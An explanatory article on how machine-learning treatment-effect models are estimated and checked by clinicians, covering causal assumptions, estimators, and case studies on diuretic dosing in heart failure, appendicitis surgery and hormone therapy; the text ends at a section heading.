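# Human oversight of machine-learning treatment-effect models in patient care

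## What a treatment-effect model estimates and what it must assume

A treatment-effect model estimates how much a treatment would change the outcome of patients with given characteristics. The van der Schaar Lab's *What is Individualised Treatment Effect Inference?* gives a typical question: how much would weight loss improve the survival of a 60-year-old with diabetes and heart disease? Researchers fit these models to randomized trials or to routine data, such as electronic health records, insurance claims and disease registries. Many newer models use machine learning, and this field is called causal machine learning.

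These models attract interest because an ordinary trial usually reports the average effect across its participants, which can hide large differences between patients. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager, 2025) gives the example of hospitalizing suicidal patients who arrive at an emergency department. Several observational studies and two small experiments had found that hospitalization had no average effect on later suicidal behaviour. Ross and colleagues then found, in another observational study, one group of patients whom hospitalization seemed to help and another whom it seemed to harm.

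Software can turn such an estimate into a recommendation for a doctor's current patient, but the estimate depends on assumptions about why past patients received the treatments they did. Doctors often know more about those reasons than a database contains, so they have a role in checking the model as well as using it.

### High risk and high benefit

Most prediction models in medicine estimate risk, such as the probability that a patient will develop diabetes. A treatment-effect model estimates how that probability would change if the patient took an antidiabetic drug. This example comes from *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024).

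A patient at high risk may still gain little from treatment. People with chronic kidney disease face a very high risk of heart attack and stroke, and statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent both in many other groups. *Choosing statins* summarizes two placebo-controlled trials in patients on dialysis. In the 4D trial of 1,255 patients with type 2 diabetes, atorvastatin lowered LDL cholesterol by 42% but did not significantly reduce the combined rate of cardiac death, heart attack and stroke. In the AURORA trial, 396 patients on rosuvastatin and 408 on placebo had a major cardiovascular event (hazard ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.11). A risk model would put these patients at the top of a list for treatment, although the trials give little reason to think they would benefit.

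In the SHARP trial of a statin combined with ezetimibe, the relative benefit looked similar in patients on dialysis and those not on it, according to *Intensive Lipid-Lowering Therapy Following Acute Coronary Syndrome*, but the trial had too few dialysis patients for a firm conclusion. The guidelines compared in *Comparison of Current International Guidelines for the Management of Dyslipidemia* advise patients already on a statin to continue it during haemodialysis, but do not recommend starting one.

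Risk still matters to benefit, because patients at higher risk often gain more in absolute terms when a treatment's relative effect is constant. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a treatment that lowers every patient's log-odds of the outcome by 1. A patient whose risk is 50% without treatment drops to 27%, a gain of 23 percentage points. A patient who starts at 27% drops to 12%, a gain of 15 points. Ranking patients by risk is a less reliable guide to benefit when the relative effect itself varies, as it may in dialysis.

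Two studies suggest that the difference can be large, but neither is conclusive. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports a reanalysis of SPRINT, a large trial of intensive blood pressure control. Treating everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130 mmHg gave an estimated risk reduction of 1.65 percentage points, compared with 9.36 points from treating those for whom a model predicted a benefit. The reanalysis was done after the trial ended and covered only that trial, so the gap could shrink in new patients.

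Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, compared two ways of choosing which patients should get calls and visits from a care team. The patients were on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Clinics that ranked patients by predicted benefit had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months than clinics that ranked them by predicted risk. The clinics were not randomized, and some authors worked for the company that provides the service.

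A risk model trained on routine records may also reflect doctors' decisions rather than the course of a disease. Varoquaux (2024), a machine-learning researcher at the French institute Inria, said in a webinar that a model that predicted intensive care had "only captured doctors' decisions, optimal or not", and he judged it unsuitable for medical decisions.

### Potential outcomes and the individualized treatment effect

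Statisticians define the effect of a treatment through potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome that a patient would have with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome that the same patient would have without it. The effect in that patient is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Since each patient either gets the treatment or does not, one of the two terms is always missing. Sverdrup and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical patients:

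| Patient | Received | Outcome with treatment | Outcome without treatment | Outcome on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treatment | Sick | Sick | Sick |
| 2 | No treatment | Healthy | Sick | Sick |
| 3 | Treatment | Healthy | Sick | Healthy |

A hospital has only the "Received" and "Outcome on record" columns. Patient 3 recovered after treatment, but the hospital cannot tell whether the patient would have recovered anyway. Patient 2 stayed sick without treatment, and nobody will learn that the treatment would have worked.

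What researchers can hope to estimate is an average over similar patients. The individualized treatment effect, also called the conditional average treatment effect, is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here X stands for the recorded characteristics, x for one profile (such as a 55-year-old woman with a given blood pressure and no past trauma), and E for the average. If Y is 1 when a bad event such as death occurs and 0 otherwise, then τ(x) = −0.03 means that treatment lowers the risk of that event by three percentage points among patients with profile x.

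The word "individualized" is somewhat misleading. Hoogland and colleagues point out that the quantity is an average over people who share a profile, not the effect on any one person. An effect of −0.03 could mean that treatment saves three patients in a hundred and makes no difference to the other 97, or that it saves ten and kills seven. Even a perfect estimate of τ(x) would not distinguish these cases, because the average is the same in both.

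For the same reason, a validation team, the staff who test a model before a hospital uses it, cannot score a treatment-effect model as they would a diagnostic one. They test a diagnostic model on patients left out of the training data, comparing each prediction with the patient's diagnosis. No patient's record contains the true effect of a treatment, so the team cannot check a treatment-effect model's predictions this way. Developers have the same problem during training. According to *High Resolution Treatment Effects Estimation*, they cannot train a model by minimizing its error in the individual effect, because they never observe that effect.

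Feuerriegel and colleagues discuss two workarounds and find problems with both. A team can check how well the model predicts the outcomes that did occur, but this does not test its estimate of the treatment effect. If age and severity explain most deaths, a model could ignore the drug and still predict deaths well. Alternatively, a team can fill in the missing outcomes with a separate model and compare the estimates with those. The result depends on the separate model's accuracy, and the method tends to favour some kinds of estimator over others. Feuerriegel and colleagues consider randomized data the best basis for evaluation, since a team can at least compare predicted with observed effects in groups of patients.

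### Three assumptions

Researchers need three assumptions to estimate τ(x) from the records. The variable W equals 1 for patients who received the treatment and 0 for those who did not.

Consistency means that the outcome on record equals the potential outcome under the treatment the patient actually received:

Y = W·Y(1) + (1 − W)·Y(0)

The consistency assumption fails if "treatment" covers several different things. Hoogland and colleagues mention a drug that patients start at different times and take at different doses and for different lengths of time. Consistency is usually paired with an assumption of no interference, which means that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome. Sverdrup and colleagues describe how interference could occur when a patient learns coping skills in behavioural therapy and passes them on to an untreated patient in a support group. A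 validation team can look up doses and start dates where the records include them, but judging whether patients influence one another mostly takes clinical knowledge.

Overlap means that patients of every profile had some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it. The probability of treatment for a given profile is the propensity score, e(x) = P(W = 1 | X = x), and overlap requires

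0 < e(x) < 1 for every x

If an emergency department hospitalizes every suicidal patient with severe thought disturbance, its records contain no such patient who went home, and no method can estimate from them what hospitalization does for this group. Of the three assumptions, overlap is the easiest to check. The team estimates the propensity scores, plots them and looks for values close to 0 or 1. It can exclude patients with such scores from the analysis, and the hospital should then not use the model for similar patients. The check covers only recorded characteristics. If doctors always withheld a drug from frail patients and the records do not include frailty, the plot may not reveal the lack of overlap.

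No hidden confounding means that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment had nothing further to do with how they would fare:

{Y(1), Y(0)} ⫫ W | X

A confounder is a factor that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors give the stronger drug to sicker patients and the records do not capture how sick they were, the drug will look worse than it is. The bias can be large enough to make a helpful treatment look harmful, or the reverse. Statins in dialysis patients may be an example of confounding. *The lipid story in chronic kidney disease* recounts that observational studies had linked them to lower mortality before the large trials failed to confirm a benefit.

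Together the assumptions allow researchers to replace potential outcomes with observed ones. For the treated,

E[Y(1) | X = x] = E[Y(1) | W = 1, X = x] = E[Y | W = 1, X = x]

The first equality uses the absence of hidden confounding and the second uses consistency. The same argument works for the untreated, which gives

τ(x) = E[Y | W = 1, X = x] − E[Y | W = 0, X = x]

Overlap ensures that both treatment groups contain patients to average over. An analyst can compute everything on the right-hand side from the records. The result equals the treatment effect only if the first equality holds. Sverdrup and colleagues call the assumption behind that equality "fundamentally untestable" because it concerns outcomes that nobody observed.

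Software packages offer refutation tests. In one, the analyst replaces the real treatment with a random variable and checks that the estimated effect falls to zero. In another, the analyst adds a random variable to the patient characteristics and checks that the estimate does not change much. These tests can expose programming errors and unstable models, but they reveal little about hidden confounding. A random treatment has no connection to the missing confounder, so its estimated effect should fall to zero whether or not the original estimate was biased. Sensitivity analysis addresses hidden confounding more directly by calculating how strong a confounder would have to be to overturn a conclusion, but someone still has to judge whether a confounder that strong is plausible.

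### What randomization secures

A randomized trial assigns treatment by chance. The propensity score is therefore known (0.5 for everyone in a simple trial with two equal arms), overlap holds by design, and no confounder, recorded or not, can influence the assignment. A treatment-effect model built on trial data doesn't need to assume that every confounder was recorded, which is the least testable assumption.

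Randomization protects against hidden confounding at the moment patients are assigned to a treatment. Hoogland and colleagues note that this protection covers the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of assigning patients to a treatment whether or not they take it. An analyst who wants the effect among patients who took the drug as instructed must again assume no hidden confounding, because patients who keep taking a drug may differ from those who stop. Randomization also does not ensure that the treatment is well defined or that patients do not influence one another.

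Sample size is a more practical difficulty. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 profiles. If 10,000 trial patients were spread evenly across them, each profile would have about ten patients, with five in each arm, far too few to estimate a difference in risk. Researchers therefore need a model that uses data from similar profiles to estimate the effect for each one, and the estimates depend on how the model combines those data. Searching many characteristics for differences in effect also turns up some differences that are due to chance.

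Trial participants are also often unrepresentative of the patients doctors see in routine care, and trials tend to leave out vulnerable groups such as pregnant women. Patients in routine care may take their medicines less reliably than trial participants do. A model that performs well within a trial can therefore be wrong for a hospital whose patients the trial would have excluded.

### How the estimates are made

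The simplest approach, called the S-learner, trains one model on all the data to predict the outcome from the patient's characteristics and the treatment. To estimate the effect for a patient, the analyst runs the model once with the treatment set to "yes" and once with it set to "no", then subtracts the second prediction from the first. The estimates depend on how much the model allows the effect to vary between patients. A logistic regression without interaction terms (terms that combine treatment with another characteristic) forces the relative effect to be the same for everyone, and a machine-learning model may give the treatment too little weight if other characteristics predict the outcome much better.

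The T-learner trains two separate models, one on treated patients and one on untreated patients, and subtracts their predictions. This lets every characteristic alter the effect. Hoogland and colleagues show that in logistic regression this is equivalent to a single model with an interaction between treatment and every characteristic. However, each model is trained on only part of the data and makes its own errors. If the treated group is small, its model will be noisy, and apparent variation in benefit can be mostly noise.

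Doubly robust learners combine an outcome model with a model of the propensity score. The analyst first predicts each patient's risk with treatment, μ₁(x), and without it, μ₀(x), and then corrects the difference using the outcome that actually occurred:

ψ = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + W·(Y − μ₁(x))/e(x) − (1 − W)·(Y − μ₀(x))/(1 − e(x))

Another model then predicts ψ from the patient's characteristics. Suppose that the true risk with treatment is 36% but the outcome model predicts 30%, that the model is right about untreated patients, and that a quarter of patients receive the treatment. The correction averages (0.36 − 0.30)/0.25 = 0.24 among treated patients and zero among the rest, so its average over all patients is 0.06, which equals the outcome model's error. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right on average if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right.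 It does not help with confounders that are missing from both. Sheth and colleagues write that their doubly robust algorithm would mitigate bias from unmeasured confounding, and a validation team should watch for this misunderstanding.

Causal forests adapt the random forest, a common prediction method that averages many decision trees. Sverdrup and colleagues describe two stages. The algorithm first predicts each patient's outcome and probability of treatment from the patient's characteristics, and subtracts these predictions from the actual outcome and treatment. It then looks for the split, say at age 25, that gives two groups whose estimated treatment effects differ most, and repeats the search within each group. An ordinary random forest would split where the outcomes differ most. Inoue gives a simplified example of one tree, where a real forest would average thousands, in which treatment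 lowers adverse events by 3.0 percentage points in women over 65 and raises them by 2.0 points in men with a systolic pressure below 140 mmHg. Causal forests provide confidence intervals, which many other methods lack. Sverdrup and colleagues warn, however, that estimates for single profiles remain very uncertain, and advise checking them on held-out data in broader groups.

There is no settled rule for choosing among these methods. Feuerriegel and colleagues suggest simple regression models for small samples and more flexible ones for large samples. *Statistical Learning for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Schuessler, Sverdrup and Tibshirani, 2025) still describes accurate estimation of individualized effects as "a major challenge". All of the methods need the same three assumptions, so switching from a regression to a forest does not reduce the problem of hidden confounding.

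### From an estimate to a recommendation

An estimate becomes a recommendation when someone sets a threshold for treatment. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a drug that lowers the relative risk of a cardiac event by 10% and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the event and the side effect are equally bad, the drug's benefit equals its harm for patients with a 10% risk of a cardiac event, because treating 100 of them prevents one event and causes one side effect. A patient who considers the side effect twice as bad should want the drug only if their risk is above 20%.

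That threshold applies to risk, and it works because the example assumes the same relative effect for everyone. A treatment-effect model allows a direct comparison. If h is the added risk of the side effect and k is how bad the patient considers it relative to the event, the treatment rule is to treat when

−τ(x) > k·h

The rule based on risk recommends the drug for a patient with a 25% risk, even if the model estimates a reduction of only half a percentage point. The rule based on effect recommends against it because the one-point harm outweighs that benefit.

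The value of k has to come from the patient, or from a doctor who has asked the patient. Developers who build a fixed threshold into the software make that judgement for the patient. Hoogland and colleagues also recommend predicting the risk under each treatment as well as the difference between them. A fall from 40% to 36% and a fall from 6% to 2% are both reductions of four percentage points, but patients may well feel differently about them.

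According to Sverdrup and colleagues, a threshold on τ(x) is the best rule if x is all that anyone knows about the patient. A doctor usually knows more. The rule also requires the true τ(x), but the software has only an estimate. When the estimate is close to the threshold, sampling error can flip the recommendation. Hidden confounding can flip it even when the estimate is far from the threshold and the confidence interval is narrow, because a larger sample does not remove the bias.

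Feuerriegel and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) consider domain knowledge the best protection against hidden confounding, so people who understand the disease and how doctors treat it should make sure the data include every important reason for choosing a treatment. They write that passing refutation tests is "no guarantee" that the assumptions hold. They recommend comparing estimates from routine data with trial results where possible, and registering the analysis plan in advance. They expect the tools to reach routine care as decision support, with clinicians making the final decision, and consider areas that lack clear guidelines the most promising. In their 2025 review, *From Prediction to Prescription*, Abecassis, Dumas and colleagues also look beyond the choice of variables, arguing that study design can "make or break" a causal conclusion.

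The case for domain knowledge is strong because it follows from the mathematics. If the data cannot confirm an assumption, support for it has to come from somewhere else. But Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that medicine does not always know the important causes of a disease, and experts cannot ask for a variable that nobody has thought of. The case for decision support is weaker because their article is a perspective and does not test whether doctors will recognize a wrong estimate.

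## Heart failure and appendicitis: building the model with clinicians

Advice to rely on domain knowledge helps little without a way to collect that knowledge from clinicians and build it into a model. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) propose a step-by-step procedure for doing this in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, and they tried it on a decision about diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys excrete more fluid.

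### A dose that helps the heart and may harm the kidneys

When the heart pumps too weakly, fluid builds up in the body, and doctors give diuretics to remove it. In 20 to 30% of patients admitted to hospital with acute heart failure, kidney function suddenly worsens during the stay. The diuretic may be partly to blame, because removing fluid can leave too little blood flowing through the kidneys. Doctors then have to weigh the risk of further kidney damage if they keep the dose up against the risk of leaving the patient congested with fluid if they lower it.

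No clear guidelines cover this choice. An earlier study of 277 patients with heart failure at Rambam hospital in Israel found that doctors managed kidney injury in very different ways. Similar patients had received different doses, which met the overlap requirement and made the decision a good candidate for a treatment-effect model.

### Writing down the target trial

A target trial is the randomized trial that an analysis of routine records tries to imitate. Researchers write it down before they start the analysis. Gutman and colleagues extend the idea to software: the team also writes down who will use the recommendation, what information the software will have at that moment and what it will display. They spent several months discussing these points with the clinical team and visited the wards to watch doctors treat patients. They settled on the following design:

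| Element | Heart failure study |
|---|---|
| Patients | People admitted mainly for heart failure whose creatinine rose by more than 0.3 mg/dl in hospital |
| Moment of decision | The first laboratory result that shows this rise |
| Treatments | Reduce the diuretic dose, or maintain or increase it, within 48 hours |
| Outcome | How far creatinine returns to its admission level within a week |

Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a rise suggests that they are working less well. The outcome is

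recovery = (creatinine at decision − final creatinine) / (creatinine at decision − creatinine at admission)

A patient who arrives with a creatinine of 1.0, rises to 1.5 and falls back to 1.2 has recovered by 60%.

Gutman and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their definition of treatment. Maintaining a dose and increasing it are different treatments, so combining them breaks the consistency assumption. They argue that both reflect the same intention, to put the heart first, and plan to separate them in later work. Until then, a doctor advised to "maintain or increase" a dose still has to decide which to do.

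Fixing the moment of decision determines which data the model may use and when the team starts counting outcomes. Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, show what happens when the timing is wrong. They studied 18,421 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a Boston hospital. Of these, 3,559 received albumin, a blood protein, along with the usual salt solutions. Randomized trials had found no clear effect of albumin on deaths within 28 days (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.08).

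The main analysis counted patients as treated if they received albumin within 24 hours. When Doutreligne and colleagues allowed a longer period, albumin looked much more effective. Patients who died before receiving albumin counted as untreated, while everyone in the albumin group had survived long enough to receive it. A longer period therefore put more early deaths in the comparison group. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, and no choice of algorithm removes it.

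In the heart failure study's 48-hour window, a doctor who changes the dose on the second day may be reacting to test results that arrived too late to be included in the model's data.

### Choosing what to adjust for

One way to find confounders is to work with clinicians to draw a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A confounder has one arrow leading to the treatment and another leading to the outcome, perhaps through other variables. The graph should include factors that matter to doctors even if the hospital never recorded them, because these are the ones that could bias the estimate.

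A graph of several hundred variables is slow to draw and hard to get right. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) describes one way to make it manageable: start with the patient's discharge or death and work backwards through the events that determined its timing. Gutman and colleagues offer a simpler alternative that skips the graph. They ask clinicians two questions:

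- Which factors plausibly affected the treatment decisions in the historical data?
- Which of those factors also plausibly affected the outcome?

The first question is about what doctors did at the time, which may differ from what they would do now or what a textbook recommends. A factor that meets both conditions is a potential confounder, and the team then checks whether the records contain it.

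If a confounder is not recorded, the team looks for a proxy, a recorded variable that reflects it. Hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, can stand in for congestion because extra fluid dilutes the blood. A proxy removes only part of the confounding, since two patients with the same hematocrit may still differ in how congested they are. If an important unrecorded confounder has no good proxy, Gutman and colleagues tell the team to obtain the data or pursue a completely different analysis.

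The team also has to leave some variables out, especially those the treatment affects. Suppose that reducing the diuretic helps the kidneys only by keeping blood pressure up. The next day, 80% of patients on the reduced dose have adequate pressure, compared with 40% of those on the higher dose. Kidneys recover in 60% of patients with adequate pressure and 20% of those with low pressure, whatever the dose. Overall, 52% of patients recover on the reduced dose and 36% on the higher dose, a benefit of 16 percentage points. An analyst who adjusts for the next day's blood pressure compares only patients with equal pressure, finds no difference between the doses, and wrongly concludes that the reduction does nothing.

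Blood pressure measured before the decision, however, belongs in the model because it may well have influenced the doctor. A hospital database can store readings from before and after the decision in the same column, so the team needs the time of each measurement as well as its name to tell them apart.

Variables that affect only the outcome are worth keeping because they make the estimates more precise. Gutman and colleagues discard variables that affect only the treatment, such as a doctor's habit of prescribing high doses, because adjusting for them adds noise and can increase bias from hidden confounders. *Expert-Guided g-computation* keeps any earlier variable that causes the treatment, the outcome or both. This rule is safer when nobody is sure whether a variable affects the outcome, but it can keep variables that only add noise.

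The list of about 200 variables in the heart failure study came from the doctors' answers and earlier research, and included laboratory results, other medicines and previous admissions. The hospital's records contained every factor the doctors named. The clinical team had designed its own electronic forms for patients with heart failure and kidney injury, so a hospital without such forms might not be able to do the same.

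### Checking overlap and withholding recommendations

To check overlap, Gutman and colleagues trained a model to estimate each patient's propensity score, here the probability that doctors would maintain or increase the dose. They showed the clinicians the variables that most influenced the score, and the clinicians agreed that these were likely related to the decision. A variable that makes no sense to the clinicians would need investigating, because it could point to a data error or to a reason for treatment that nobody had mentioned.

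A very accurate propensity model would mean the treatments were hard to compare. If it could separate the two groups of patients perfectly, doctors would be treating each kind of patient in only one way, and there would be no similar patients who had received different treatments. The model in this study had an area under the curve of 0.698 on validation data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

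The team set the limits of acceptable overlap at propensity scores of 0.21 and 0.9. Of the 530 patients in the test set, 461 fell within these limits. The other 69 would receive no recommendation, and their doctors would decide as usual. Doctors nearly always make the same choice for patients with extreme scores, so advice is probably least needed for them. Gutman and colleagues suggest asking the clinicians whether the choice for such patients is in fact obvious. If it isn't, the data or the model may be missing something.

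In decision support, excluding patients limits who gets advice, provided that the software applies the same exclusions when doctors use it. In a study of an average effect, excluding patients instead changes the population that the result describes.

Gutman and colleagues also propose withholding advice when the plausible range for a patient's effect includes both benefit and harm. They calculated this range with a sensitivity analysis that let a hidden confounder shift the odds of treatment by only about 11%. Even so, another 139 patients lost their recommendation, about three in ten of those who remained. (The paper gives the number remaining as both 461 and 481.) For these patients, a small gap in the records could reverse the advice.

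### Testing the treatment rule on past patients

Gutman and colleagues used data from 2,157 hospital stays between 2004 and 2015, with 1,305 for training, 322 for validation and 530 for testing. Before analyzing the real outcomes, they ran a simulation that kept the real patients and doses but replaced the outcomes with artificial ones, so they knew the best dose for each patient. Most of the methods produced rules that did better than the doctors' choices, and the estimated performance of those rules was close to their true performance. This suggests that the sample was large enough. It is not evidence against hidden confounding, because the artificial outcomes depended only on recorded variables and random noise.

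Nobody had treated patients according to the new rules, so the team used off-policy evaluation to estimate from past records how patients would have fared under them. They used a doubly robust estimate, which corrects the predicted outcomes with the real outcomes of patients who happened to receive the recommended dose. In the correction, a patient who had a 25% chance of receiving that dose counts four times, because that patient also represents three similar patients who received the other dose.

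The table compares two of the machine-learning rules with simpler alternatives. Ridge is a form of linear regression, and XGBoost combines many decision trees.

| Treatment rule | Estimated average kidney recovery | Return to hospital with heart failure within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual choices | 22.1% | Comparison |
| Ridge | 45.8% | Similar to reducing every dose |
| XGBoost | 40.9% | Lower than with doctors' choices |
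| Reduce every dose | 37.6% | Higher than with doctors' choices |
| Maintain or increase every dose | 13.4% | Similar to XGBoost |

Gutman and colleagues drew 10,000 random resamples of the test patients to see how stable these results were. Ridge beat the doctors' choices in 9,972 of them and XGBoost in 9,850. Ridge beat the simple rule of reducing every dose in 8,058 and XGBoost in 6,339, but neither advantage over that rule was statistically significant. On kidney recovery alone, the study gives little evidence that tailoring the dose to the patient works better than lowering it for everyone.

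The case for tailoring treatment depends on readmissions, because XGBoost appeared to improve kidney recovery without increasing them. This result is tentative because some patients may have died before they could be readmitted, and the confounders for readmission may differ from those for kidney recovery. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the doctors, who were trying to protect both the heart and the kidneys, while the models were trained only to improve kidney recovery.

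The two best models, Ridge and XGBoost, also differed in their estimates for individual patients. The correlation between their estimated effects in the training data was only 0.22. In Gutman and colleagues' own procedure, low agreement is a warning sign of possible unobserved confounding. Two rules with similar overall scores can still give the same patient opposite advice, and the doctor cannot use those scores to choose between them.

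The resamples measure the effect of chance, so they don't reveal hidden confounding either. The 22.1% for the doctors is the average in the records, but every other figure for kidney recovery depends on the assumption that the records contain all the confounders. If doctors kept the dose high in patients who looked badly congested, and the congestion itself slowed their recovery, reducing every dose would look better than it is.

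Another study of diuretics had the same difficulty. *Dialysis Risk Prediction and Treatment Effect Estimation for AKI patients* (2026) reports that loop diuretics, the type used in heart failure, raised the predicted risk of dialysis by 0.7 percentage points in patients with acute kidney injury. The paper presents this only as a hypothesis, because the condition that led doctors to prescribe the drug could explain the difference. Gutman and colleagues likewise write that the ultimate test of their system would be a clinical trial comparing patients' outcomes with and without its recommendations.

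### Appendicitis in patients with several conditions

Moler-Zapata, Hutchings and colleagues (2024), in *An Approach for Combining Clinical Judgment with Machine Learning*, asked clinicians which patients might respond differently to treatment. The study compared emergency surgery for acute appendicitis with other strategies, such as antibiotics with the option of a later operation. Trials had found similar results for the two approaches but had excluded older patients and included few with several long-term conditions. The study covered 24,312 such patients at 175 English hospitals, and 15% of the patients did not have emergency surgery. The outcome was the number of days a patient spent alive and out of hospital during the next 90 days.

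Six clinicians took part: four surgeons, an intensive care specialist and an anaesthetist, each with at least 25 years of experience. After a group discussion, each separately rated 28 long-term conditions as low, medium or high priority, based on whether the condition influenced the choice of treatment, changed its effect, or both. Agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. Nine conditions averaged at least medium priority, including cancer, dementia, diabetes and chronic heart failure. Stroke was then excluded because only 42 patients had a record of it.

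Using one rating for both questions is convenient but loses information, because a medium rating could mean either that a condition influences the choice of treatment or that it changes the treatment's effect. A condition that influences the choice may be a confounder, while one that changes the effect is useful for deciding which patients should get separate estimates.

Moler-Zapata and colleagues required the outcome model to include the clinicians' choices and used an algorithm called LASSO to search more than 500 candidate variables and combinations for others. LASSO drops variables that add little to a prediction. The only single condition it added was chronic hepatitis B, but it also selected combinations involving hypertension and peripheral vascular disease, neither of which the clinicians had prioritized.

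Without emergency surgery, patients spent an average of 4.6 more days alive and out of hospital (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 7.0). The estimates varied widely between groups. Patients with both chronic heart failure and chronic kidney disease gained 21.2 days (1.8 to 40.5), while those with cancer and hypertension lost 10.4 (−29.8 to 9.1), although that interval includes a possible gain. Moler-Zapata and colleagues caution that so many comparisons will produce some false findings, and that the results are not a strong basis for treating these groups differently.

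The clinicians' ratings had little effect on the group estimates, which stayed much the same whether the team used only the clinicians' choices of variables, only the algorithm's or both. This is reassuring about the choice of variables, although Moler-Zapata and colleagues note that it is not a formal test for bias.

The clinicians had more influence on how the team reported the results. In six meetings of 30 to 60 minutes, they asked for the size of each group and the share of its patients who avoided emergency surgery. Some wanted related groups side by side, and others wanted the largest effects first, so the team built an interactive tool that lets users choose. The clinicians also pointed out that the data did not record the stage of a cancer, the type of diabetes or whether a patient's hypertension was under control. A doctor who knows these details about a patient has good reason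 to treat the group average with caution.

All six clinicians were co-authors, and other surgeons might have given different ratings. The co-authors' familiarity with the project made the discussions easier, but a hospital that adopts such a model should also consult some of its own clinicians.

### Do doctors weigh only a few factors?

Gutman and colleagues suggest that a team can uncover most confounders through interviews, because people usually consider only a limited number of factors when they make a decision. They cite research on decision-making in general and on medical reasoning, including Herbert Simon's 1955 article on the limits of rational choice. They add that the team should take non-conscious factors into account.

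The argument is useful because it makes the team's task manageable. To rule out hidden confounding, the team needs to know the reasons doctors chose a treatment, which are far fewer than the factors that affect recovery. But the hospital may never have recorded one of those reasons, and a single strong confounder missing from the data is enough to bias the estimate.

In the appendicitis study, for example, the clinicians knew that a patient's physiological state, such as how sick the patient is on arrival, can affect the decision to operate, but the national database did not include it. Moler-Zapata and colleagues therefore didn't rely on adjustment alone. They also used the fact that some hospitals operate less readily than others. Patients in an emergency are unlikely to choose a hospital for this reason, so a hospital's tendency to operate can act somewhat like random assignment. This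 method, called instrumental variable analysis, has its own assumption, that the hospital's tendency affects patients only through the treatment they receive. That assumption would fail if hospitals that operate less often also gave better care in ways that the team's adjustments for quality missed.

Unconscious cues are harder to deal with. A doctor may sense that a patient is deteriorating from their colour or breathing but be unable to name the sign afterwards, so an interview will not reveal it. Watching doctors at work, as Gutman and colleagues did, may reveal some of these cues. Having many doctors can also lengthen the list of factors. Each may weigh only a few, but more than 2,000 decisions over 11 years could involve many more, including those weighed by doctors who have since left.

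With about 200 variables, the propensity model predicted the doctors' choices only moderately well, with an area under the curve of 0.698. Doctors may have disagreed about how to dose similar patients, which would help the analysis, or they may have been responding to something outside the records, which could ruin it. The propensity model's result is compatible with both explanations.

Doutreligne and colleagues provide some evidence on how complete the list has to be. They used expert knowledge to draw a causal graph for the albumin study, then repeated the analysis with fewer variables and compared the results with those of the randomized trials. Leaving out the other drugs patients had received made little or no difference, but leaving out the biological measurements, or keeping only social and demographic variables, produced a large bias. Minor departures from the experts' graph affected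 the results no more than choosing too rigid a statistical model did.

A team can therefore accept some disagreement about minor variables and focus on how sick the patients were when doctors chose the treatment. The result comes from one hospital and concerns an average effect, so it may not hold for estimates for individual patients. Doutreligne and colleagues could remove only variables that the hospital had recorded, so their experiment could not detect the effect of an unrecorded sign of severe illness, which could matter as much as the biological measurements did.

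## Hormone therapy and heart disease: testing for hidden confounding

A randomized trial of the same treatment can expose bias from confounders missing from the records. Menopausal hormone therapy is the best-known example. Observational studies had linked it to less coronary heart disease, but a large trial then found no protection.

### The nurses' data and the trial

Hormone therapy replaces the oestrogen that the ovaries stop producing at menopause. Women who still have a uterus usually take a progestin as well. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, prescriptions in the United States rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because observational studies suggested that the hormones did more than relieve hot flushes. A 1998 meta-analysis of those studies estimated that women taking both hormones had 0.66 times the coronary risk of other women (95% confidence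 interval 0.53 to 0.84).

The Nurses' Health Study, which sent nurses a questionnaire every two years, gave a similar result. Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000), in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, followed 70,533 women for up to 20 years. Adjusted only for age, the coronary risk of women currently taking hormones was 0.54 times that of women who had never taken them. The current users also tended to be leaner and to smoke less. Adjusting for these and other risk factors raised the figure to 0.61 (0.52 to 0.71), and adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it only to 0.64.

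The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Its first report, in 2002, gave a hazard ratio for coronary disease of 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63), a 29% higher rate of events in the hormone group. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) gave a final ratio of 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54), or 39 cases per 10,000 women a year compared with 33 in the placebo group. The excess was clearest in the first year, when the ratio was 1.81 (1.09 to 3.01).

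The investigators looked at the data repeatedly during the trial, and adjusting for this widens the overall interval to 0.97–1.60. The trial therefore gives stronger evidence against a large protective effect than for harm over the whole period.

### How much of the gap was confounding?

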